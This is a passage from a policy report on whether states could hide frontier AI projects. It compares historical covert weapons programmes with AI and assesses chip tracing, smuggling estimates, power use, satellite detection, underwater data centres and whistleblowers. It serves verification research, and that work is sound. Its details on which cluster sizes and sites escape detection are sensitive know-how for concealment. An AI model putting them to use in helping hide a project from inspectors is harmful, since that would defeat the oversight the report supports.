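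Secrecy also makes abuse easier. Unnamed officials told a newspaper that the classified contract between Anthropic and the government will bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. Citizens cannot read that clause or find out for themselves if the agency breaks it, so they have to hope that someone with a clearance will check.

### Committees, inspectors and judges

American law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Committee members can hold closed hearings, withhold funding and ask agencies for documents. Congress must also approve the $9 billion for chips, which gives it a good opportunity to ask how they will be used. For the most sensitive military programmes, however, the defence secretary may brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. These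 legislators usually cannot consult outside experts, and few of them could judge on their own whether somebody had given a model a secret loyalty.

The CIA's interrogation programme shows that a legislative committee can establish the facts about a secret programme, but can take years to do so. The CIA began using torture in 2002 and did not brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee until September 2006, on the day the president told the public. The committee opened an investigation in 2009, during which CIA staff searched computers that the committee was using. In 2014 it published a summary, which found that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. By then twelve years had passed since the programme began, and an AI project could finish several generations of models in that time.

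A legislator who discovers something alarming may be unable to tell the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting records of almost everyone's phone calls. The Constitution would have protected Wyden from prosecution if he had disclosed the secret in a Senate speech, but he would probably have lost access to further classified information.

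Inspectors general work inside agencies and can read classified files, interview staff and receive complaints. They could be the best placed of these overseers to catch a concealed AI accident, if they had technical staff. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an investigation on national security grounds, as long as Congress gets an explanation. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

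Courts can act only when someone brings a case. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who had brought it could not prove that the agency was watching them. The secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance did not need a challenger, because the government came to it for permission. In 2009 it found that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules on phone records for years, and it imposed restrictions but kept renewing the phone records programme. Snowden's disclosures later made a public challenge possible, and in 2015 an ordinary appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme.

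Closed oversight can therefore correct an agency that breaks a known rule, but it is much worse at noticing when everyone involved has accepted a bad rule. The phone records programme shows why Pozen's point about the variety of people who know a secret matters here. It had passed through all three branches of government, yet other lawyers saw it differently once they could read about it. Congress could widen the group of people who know about a secret AI programme without publishing any model weights. It could give a permanent team of cleared AI specialists, independent of the agency concerned, access to the training data, logs and test results. It could also require a short annual public statement of how many frontier models the government had trained, roughly how much compute they took and how many serious incidents occurred. A foreign intelligence service would learn something from that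 statement, but probably less than it already knew.

China has no equivalent of Wyden or of the Senate committee's report. Its courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party, and the army's discipline inspectors answer to the same leadership that runs its programmes. The inspectors do investigate corruption. In July 2023 the military's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corrupt procurement going back to 2017, and senior officers later fell from power. Chinese leaders have good reason to want to know about contractors who cheat them or an AI system that does not work, but the inspectors are much less likely to object to a dangerous project that the leadership wants.

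The remaining scrutiny comes from analysts abroad, who can read the tenders that the Chinese army advertises to get private firms to compete for its business. The army can stop advertising sensitive tenders whenever it decides that secrecy is worth the higher prices that come with less competition.

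## How secret weapons programmes were hidden and found

An army that stops advertising its tenders still needs buildings, equipment and staff. Secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes needed them too, so their history is a fair test of Hibbard's claim that a large project is hard to hide. Governments have hidden some very large programmes, but seldom from everyone.

### The Manhattan Project

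The American project to build an atomic bomb ran from 1942 to 1945, cost nearly $2 billion and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not know what they were making. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, began asking about the project's factories, but the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Germany and Japan never discovered how far the Americans had got, and the public learned of the bomb only after it had destroyed Hiroshima.

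The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project much earlier. Its spies, most of whom acted from political conviction, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and methods of enriching uranium, according to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*. Responsibility for catching them was split among several agencies, and the project needed scientists too urgently to be selective. The essay also finds that the project's leaders put avoiding domestic political oversight ahead of preventing espionage, and Stalin knew more about the bomb than almost any member of Congress.

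Keeping research out of journals left a clue that secret work was under way. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to stop colleagues from publishing work on chain reactions. They failed at first, but American journals later held such papers back. TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it had cut its issues from two a month to one.

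In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an officer, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from the foreign journals he read. He concluded from their absence that Western scientists were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Spies in London had reported British plans in 1941, so Flyorov's letter was not Moscow's first warning.

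### Biopreparat and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that the original British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

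Nuclear negotiators had faced the same difficulty a decade before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins a set of warnings about AI with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests out of the ban. The biological weapons negotiators also gave up inspections, but did not limit their ban to what each side could detect from a distance.

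Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Part of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants could start making agents within a year of an order, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of his history of the programme in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

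Soviet officials classified their biological weapons programme more highly than their nuclear weapons because it was illegal. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) thinks that only a few people on the General Staff knew about the programme when its expansion began. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the army planned to use what they made.

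Outsiders had an early clue to the Soviet germ weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk, drifted over a residential area and killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site.

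The secret came out in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The programme had by then violated the treaty for 14 years, and within months it had proof-tested 13 agents. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it existed in 1992, but Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

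Honest disclosure by the United States did little good among Soviet officials who had reasons to disbelieve it. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 and let journalists watch the destruction of the stockpile, but the KGB, the Soviet secret police, told weapons scientists that the programme was continuing. When the Soviet health minister visited the former American laboratories in 1972, he complained that his tour was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth and may not have passed it on.

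Openness also helped the Soviet programme directly. Its scientists learned about spreading germs as an aerosol from two books by an American weapons researcher. The Pentagon also carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets, which Leitenberg says the Soviets apparently copied. These examples are a reason to withhold technical details, which a government can do while still admitting that a programme exists.

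### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But between 1981 and 1991 it ran a secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Davis and Kay, who had served on the inspection teams that uncovered the programme, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it cost $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

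Much of Iraq's secret nuclear work began at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. Under their agreement, they could visit only facilities holding nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Those facilities covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). An earth bank at least 30 metres high surrounded the site, and an inspector interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recalls that the inspectors did not know what was going on behind it. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

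Foreign experts were also looking for centrifuges, but Iraq had invested most heavily in calutrons, which use huge magnets to separate the two main isotopes of uranium. The United States had abandoned the method after the 1940s. Iraq started from unclassified Manhattan Project data and added modern electronics. It ordered the iron for the magnets from European foundries as rough castings, too crude to arouse suspicion, and finished them in Iraq.

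During the 1991 Gulf War, American planners thought Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, might be a missile or centrifuge factory. A plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people rushing equipment out, so bombers destroyed the site. The ceasefire required Iraq to admit UN inspectors, who visited in May and still could not tell what the plant was for.

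An Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a giant calutron project. Satellite pictures showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs as soon as the inspectors had left. A veteran of the American calutron programme recognised the layout of Oak Ridge in the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and sorted them into two piles, one for each stage of enrichment. In late June a team arrived unannounced at a military camp where Iraq had taken the discs. While guards kept the inspectors at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove after the convoy and, under fire from Iraqi security men, photographed the discs, which were calutron magnets.

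Iraq declared its enrichment work in July, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. It kept denying any plan for a weapon until inspectors seized the design papers that September. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb. The discovery came in time only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Otherwise the inspectors would probably have kept checking the same quarter of Tuwaitha.

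### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) traces it directly to the failure in Iraq. Each state can choose whether to adopt the protocol. A state that does must describe its whole nuclear fuel cycle, not just its stock of nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, and they can ask for access elsewhere if they have a question or find an inconsistency. They can also take environmental samples outside declared facilities by wiping surfaces for particles too small to see.

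The negotiators had to compromise on some of this. States report exports of specialised nuclear equipment but not imports, and the lists leave out dual-use goods like those Iraq had bought. Adoption is also incomplete. By the end of 2024, 137 states had the protocol in force and 47 had ordinary safeguards without it, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Iran and Syria did not have the protocol in force when they built the plants that later caused the most alarm.

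### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Inspectors arrived the following February and found underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. Construction had gone on for about two years, but Iran admitted it had been working on centrifuges for 18 years. Under the old rules, a state had to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA had changed this in 1992, but Iran had not accepted the change, so it could argue that hiding the building was legal. It could not make that argument about the uranium it had secretly used to test centrifuges.

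Environmental samples also exposed hidden nuclear work. Iran kept IAEA inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran until it had renovated the site, but they still found particles of highly enriched uranium there. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand parts. The IAEA later found that this was mostly true, which drew attention to the smuggling network that had supplied the parts, run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

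Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew. American officials said they had watched the site for years, so Iran had hidden the plant better from the inspectors and the public than from its main adversary. Neither plant had contributed to a weapon by the time it became public. Iran later used both to enrich uranium to near weapons grade, and the United States bombed them in June 2025.

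Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001, with North Korean help. It put a false roof and walls around the building to disguise its shape, buried the cooling pipes and left the site without visible air defences. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but could not identify it until 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside. Israel bombed it that September, shortly before the reactor could start up. The IAEA had not known about the site and received the evidence seven months after the bombing. Its inspectors found particles of processed uranium there, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

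### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs between the late 1970s and 1989. Later estimates put the workforce at about 1,000 people over the life of the programme. South Africa then dismantled the bombs and joined the NPT in 1991, but kept them secret until President F. W. de Klerk announced them to parliament in March 1993.

Foreign governments had suspected for years that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from the United States and other governments stopped the test, but South Africa still built the bombs. Foreign governments also knew that it had an enrichment plant, which it would not let the IAEA inspect. In this report's terms, the plant was opaque and the arsenal was covert. After de Klerk disclosed the weapons in his speech, inspectors could check his account by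 comparing the plant's operating records with the uranium recovered from them.

### Which signs worked

| Programme | Size | Years hidden | Who was deceived | What gave it away | Found before the capability existed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nearly 130,000 people; $2 billion | 1942–1945 | US public, most of Congress, Germany, Japan | Spies; silence in journals | Yes by Moscow, no by the others |
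| Soviet biological weapons | 40–50 facilities | 1975–1989 (in breach of the treaty) | Other treaty members; Western intelligence about its scale | Defector | No |
| Iraq | 27,000 people; $5–10 billion | 1981–1991 | IAEA, Western intelligence | Lost war, defector, imagery, surprise inspection | Yes, by 18–30 months |
| Natanz | Halls for 50,000 centrifuges | About 2000–2002 | IAEA, public | Exile group; samples revealed more | Yes |
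| Fordow | 3,000 centrifuges | Until 2009 | IAEA, public | Foreign intelligence | Yes |
| Al Kibar | One reactor | About 2001–2007 | IAEA; Western intelligence for several years | Photographs from inside | Yes, narrowly |
| South Africa | Six bombs; about 1,000 people | Late 1970s–1993 | Public; foreign governments lacked proof | Its own announcement | No |

Human sources contributed most to exposing these programmes. Satellites photographed Tarmiya and Al Kibar, but analysts did not know what either building was for until someone with inside knowledge explained it or supplied pictures. This record fits well with Pozen's point about how many people know a secret and how varied they are. Procurement gave little warning in Iraq, where inspectors pieced together the orders afterwards. Tracking purchases worked better in 2003, when American and British officials followed a shipment of centrifuge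 parts bound for Libya and had it stopped, two months before Libya gave up its programme.

Environmental samples have mostly exposed lies about sites that inspectors already knew about. In North Korea in 1992, they showed that the government had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Finding the programme did not stop it, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Four of the seven projects were discovered before they could deliver what their owners wanted, or five if Moscow's knowledge of the Manhattan Project is counted. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about IAEA safeguards. The safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but the states concerned either abandoned their weapons programmes or were exposed before they had a bomb. South Africa is not a counterexample, because it had not accepted comprehensive safeguards when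 it built its arsenal. A researcher who compared American, British and German intelligence in the Cold War also found, in an article for Good Authority, that Western agencies had a "remarkably good record" of tracking the spread of nuclear technology.

### The programmes nobody found

These figures come only from programmes that people know about. Suppose twenty states ran covert programmes, and outsiders found eight early, found four late and never learned of the rest. Historians would know of twelve cases and report that outsiders found two-thirds of them early, when the real share was 40%.

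For nuclear weapons the gap is probably small. A state that wants to deter its enemies has to let them know it has the bomb, and most nuclear states have tested one. Secrets have also had decades to come out, and several secretive governments have fallen, leaving their files or scientists behind. An entire undiscovered arsenal from the 1980s is hard to believe in, but a few hidden warheads are more plausible. The National Academies pointed out in a study of nuclear monitoring that a state could move some weapons to a secret site and declare that it had never made them.

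Biological weapons programmes are much harder to detect than nuclear ones. Testing a germ produces no seismic signal, and a state that has banned such weapons cannot openly threaten anyone with them, so it has less reason to reveal them. If Pasechnik and a few colleagues had not left the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had survived, the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk might still be blamed on contaminated meat.

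The record can also make detection look worse than it is. Intelligence agencies keep quiet about many of their successes, and some governments never start a programme because they expect to get caught. The record also includes false alarms. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed, although the IAEA had reported weeks earlier that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before 1991, many officials were unwilling to take a lack of evidence as a sign that the programmes had ended.

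### How far the comparison with AI holds

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that the comparison is useful in one way, since in both fields one person's decision can endanger millions. But a president launches weapons that kill at once, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model to the public, a step with little precedent in nuclear history, and the harm comes later from people who misuse it.

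This is a good reason not to copy nuclear policy wholesale, but it matters less for concealed projects, which do not release their models. Her worry about one person's authority matters more for them, because people cannot object to that person's decisions if they don't know the project exists. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The Manhattan Project partly supports their argument, since its leaders kept it secret from Congress far more successfully than from Stalin.

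The materials needed for AI are mostly easier to hide than those needed for nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that monitors concentrate on the production of bomb material because it needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but companies use millions of them for ordinary business, and training a model leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. Whether outsiders could spot a large hidden stock of chips is a separate question. Anyone who steals a finished model's weights can also skip the visible stage of development, while a thief with a bomb design still has to produce the bomb material.

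Private companies employ most of the people who can build a frontier model. That should produce more leaks than a closed Soviet institute did, since staff change jobs and reporters know whom to call. But a government could also hide a secret project inside a commercial data centre, where it would look like ordinary business. Flyorov's method of looking for missing publications would work badly because AI companies already keep their best techniques to themselves. A reader could infer little from further silence, although the disappearance of a whole group of well-known researchers might stand out. Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace some of the skilled staff that a nuclear programme needs. If AI projects also come to need fewer staff, they will have fewer possible defectors.

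Speed is the most worrying difference between nuclear and AI projects. The exile group exposed Natanz after about two years of construction, which was early enough because Iran still had years of work ahead. A covert AI project could train several generations of models in two years. Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much enriched uranium makes a bomb, so Davis and Kay could say how close Iraq had come. Nobody knows how much compute, or which discovery, would give an AI project a decisive advantage, so people who uncovered a covert project might not be able to tell whether they had found it in time.

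## Whether a large AI project can be hidden

Concealed projects undermine transparency as a safety strategy only if a project can be small enough to hide and still large enough to be dangerous. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous project needs, but researchers have reasonably estimated that a government could probably hide 10,000 H100s and possibly 100,000. Leading developers have several times more than that, so a hidden project would do its own research much more slowly. It could still be dangerous if it stole a finished model, or if its owner wanted something that a weaker model could provide.

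### Tracing the chips

Hibbard listed processors first among the traces that would reveal a secret AI project, and they are still the best place to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips, while thousands of buildings could house the chips. Most data centres also do other kinds of computing, and governments will be reluctant to let inspectors into those that run their classified networks.

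Outsiders can already trace most chips to their buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI's estimates cover the owners of 78% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but the locations of only about 15%. Epoch relied on public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably find more.

Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, 1.1 million are in China, and smaller companies own many of the others. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace most of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is unreliable. Knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is or what it is computing, so a government that can direct its technology companies could run a secret project on chips whose owners are well documented. However, the million untraced chips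 probably belong to many owners, so no single project is likely to have them all.

A state would struggle to avoid the records by making its own chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex. If an agreement required every new chip to go to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to find the chips a state had hidden before joining.

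### Smuggled chips

Sales records are unreliable when buyers lie. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has led to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the processing power of 660,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, or roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

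Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusted this total down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then up for undetected smuggling. It guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000. The results are reassuringly close, but some of the same cases inform both, and the first depends heavily on the guess about undetected smuggling.

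Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. If the allegations are true, one scheme can make tens of thousands of chips disappear from the exporter's records, at least for a while.

But smuggling chips into a country is different from hiding them inside it. Vendors told reporters about orders of a few hundred chips, or occasionally a couple of thousand. When one broker arranged a $120 million order for an appliance maker, Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. A secret project would have to buy chips from many vendors without attracting attention, or get them from a Chinese manufacturer instead. Epoch AI also leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, which American rules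 generally allow. A project that rented its compute would have no building of its own to photograph, but the cloud company would know who was paying.

### Electricity and satellite images

A large cluster uses a great deal of power. One estimate for 100,000 H100s is 130 megawatts, and a newer one, which counts the servers and network switches around the chips, is about 150. The chips also run day and night, so their power use varies much less than an office block's.

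Electricity company records could help reveal a large AI project. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which the company would notice. But the records alone might not show what the site is for, because smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also use power steadily, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Foreign analysts would seldom have the records, since the electricity company may belong to the government they suspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a state might generate the power itself, because some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts.

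Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission, and cooling equipment is the most useful sign that a building is a data centre. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why performance drops so suddenly. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, yet fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building looks odd. A cluster a tenth of the size can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. They caution that the 10,000-chip threshold rests on this one study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

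Infrared images can show that a building stays at much the same temperature all day, which suggests that computers are running inside, but not whether those computers are running AI. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them. Even an excellent photograph of a roof reveals little about the work inside, as American analysts found with Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

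Detection becomes harder if the owner tries to hide the building, for example by putting it underground or making it look like an ordinary factory. Existing instruments can detect underground construction, but on their own they may not distinguish a data centre from other excavations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

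### Underwater data centres

The sea may seem a good place to hide a data centre, because it covers the building and cools the chips. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater.

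They found that supplying power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians keep such clusters running by unplugging, cleaning and replacing parts, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead, but this would be expensive and slow the project.

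Once the capsules were running, outsiders would have trouble finding them. In most coastal waters, their heat would disperse before it warmed the surface enough for a satellite to measure. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick them up, which would often put it inside the country's territorial waters. The hum of their electrical equipment would also resemble that of a wind farm or a ship.

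Building an undersea cluster would be much more conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which requires similar skills. Of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables that a large cluster would need, and satellites can track those ships. Repair ships would also have to return repeatedly. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the sea a less likely choice than an underground site or a disguised factory, where staff could reach the machines.

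### Informants and intercepted messages

People working on a secret project know what its buildings are for, which photographs can't show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers first among its checks for covert projects. It suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and payments like those from the SEC, the American financial regulator, which has given whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Most of the spies on the Manhattan Project acted from political conviction, but money could also persuade a technician with no strong views about AI to inform.

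Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so an intelligence agency might notice if dozens of them left their jobs and moved to the same town. It could also search bank records for chip purchases and listen for officials discussing the project. These methods work best against known suspects, since an agency has to know whose communications to intercept. A state that takes secrecy seriously can also keep the project's messages on closed networks.

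AI may make intercepted information less reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but surround it with disinformation, making human sources more important. It adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which could make human sources harder to meet just as agencies need them more.

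There may also be fewer people to recruit as sources if developers automate AI research. AI systems are easier to copy than human researchers and much harder to detect.

### How much China could divert

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how many chips could escape all these methods together. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks governments should do and does not predict that they will do it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays the arrival of AI far more capable than humans from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can audit.

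The scenario's Covert Project Supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Plan A*, the project's list of further research. The estimate assumes that China starts preparing a year before the agreement and that both countries carry out their plans competently.

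Those conditions affect how far the figure applies. "Unambiguous" evidence is a demanding standard, so the United States might strongly suspect China of cheating well before meeting it. But China could divert more if it prepared for longer or the Americans were careless. The figure also has little bearing on a world without an agreement, where nobody would have the right to demand customer records or inspect a suspicious warehouse.

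Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the search in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander says they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so his estimate is close to the supplement's worst case.

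Smugglers already know how to keep their names out of those customer records. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, 3% of the world's compute, is about twice the 1.4% at the top of the supplement's range. The figures measure different things, since a Chinese company can use smuggled chips in an ordinary data centre, where inspectors could find them. Still, the comparison makes 1.4% look a little low as an upper limit. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Plan A* that many members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects, and it expects that more work could improve the analysis significantly.

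### How far behind a hidden project would fall

A hidden project would have far less compute than the lawful developers, which would slow its research. *Plan A* estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a factor of 6 (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8). The slowdown is less than tenfold because researchers can partly make up for missing compute by choosing experiments carefully or running smaller ones.

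Suppose a hidden project has 500,000 H100-equivalents and lawful research has 100 million, roughly the numbers for the start of 2029 in one branch of the AI 2040 scenario. The hidden project then has 1/200 of the lawful compute. If each tenfold cut in compute slows research sixfold, the hidden project's research is about 60 times slower (6^2.3, because log₁₀ 200 is about 2.3). If each tenfold cut slows research by a factor of between 3.5 and 8, the total slowdown ranges from roughly 18 to 120.

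Working 60 times slower, the hidden project would need 60 years to make the progress that lawful developers could make in one. This calculation extrapolates an estimate that covers one factor of ten to more than two factors of ten, and it assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms. The range of 18 to 120 includes only the uncertainty about the sixfold figure, so the true uncertainty is larger.

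The slowdown also depends heavily on how many chips the project has hidden. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, half of them in lawful research, the supplement's range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world total is 200,000 to 2.8 million hidden H100-equivalents. Its central estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the project.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Lawful research has | Hidden project is slower by | Range |
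|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 times as much | About 130 times | 29–270 |
| 500,000 | 200 times as much | About 60 times | 18–120 |
| 1.5 million | 67 times as much | About 26 times | 10–44 |
| 2.8 million | 36 times as much | About 16 times | 7–25 |

Even the largest project in the table would fall well behind. Alexander reports that the group concluded a hidden project using 1.5% of compute would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

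These projects would also be much larger than any single site that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips, 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Chips two years newer than the H100 could therefore do the same work on roughly 250 megawatts. That is still a lot of power to hide in one place, so such a project would probably need several sites.

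In AI 2040, a hidden project cannot catch up with lawful developers because they keep adding chips. If an agreement stopped frontier research everywhere, a hidden project would gain on everyone else, however slowly it worked. Inspectors would therefore need to detect much smaller projects under a treaty that bans progress than under one that slows it.

### How small a dangerous project could be

A project that falls behind can still produce a dangerous model. Drafters of international agreements disagree widely about how much computation it takes to train one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed number of calculations. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ and the two most permissive at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. California's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶, lies in between.

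An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision often used for training. The training times below assume that a run achieves 40% of that rate, which is reasonable for a well-run cluster.

| H100s | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months |

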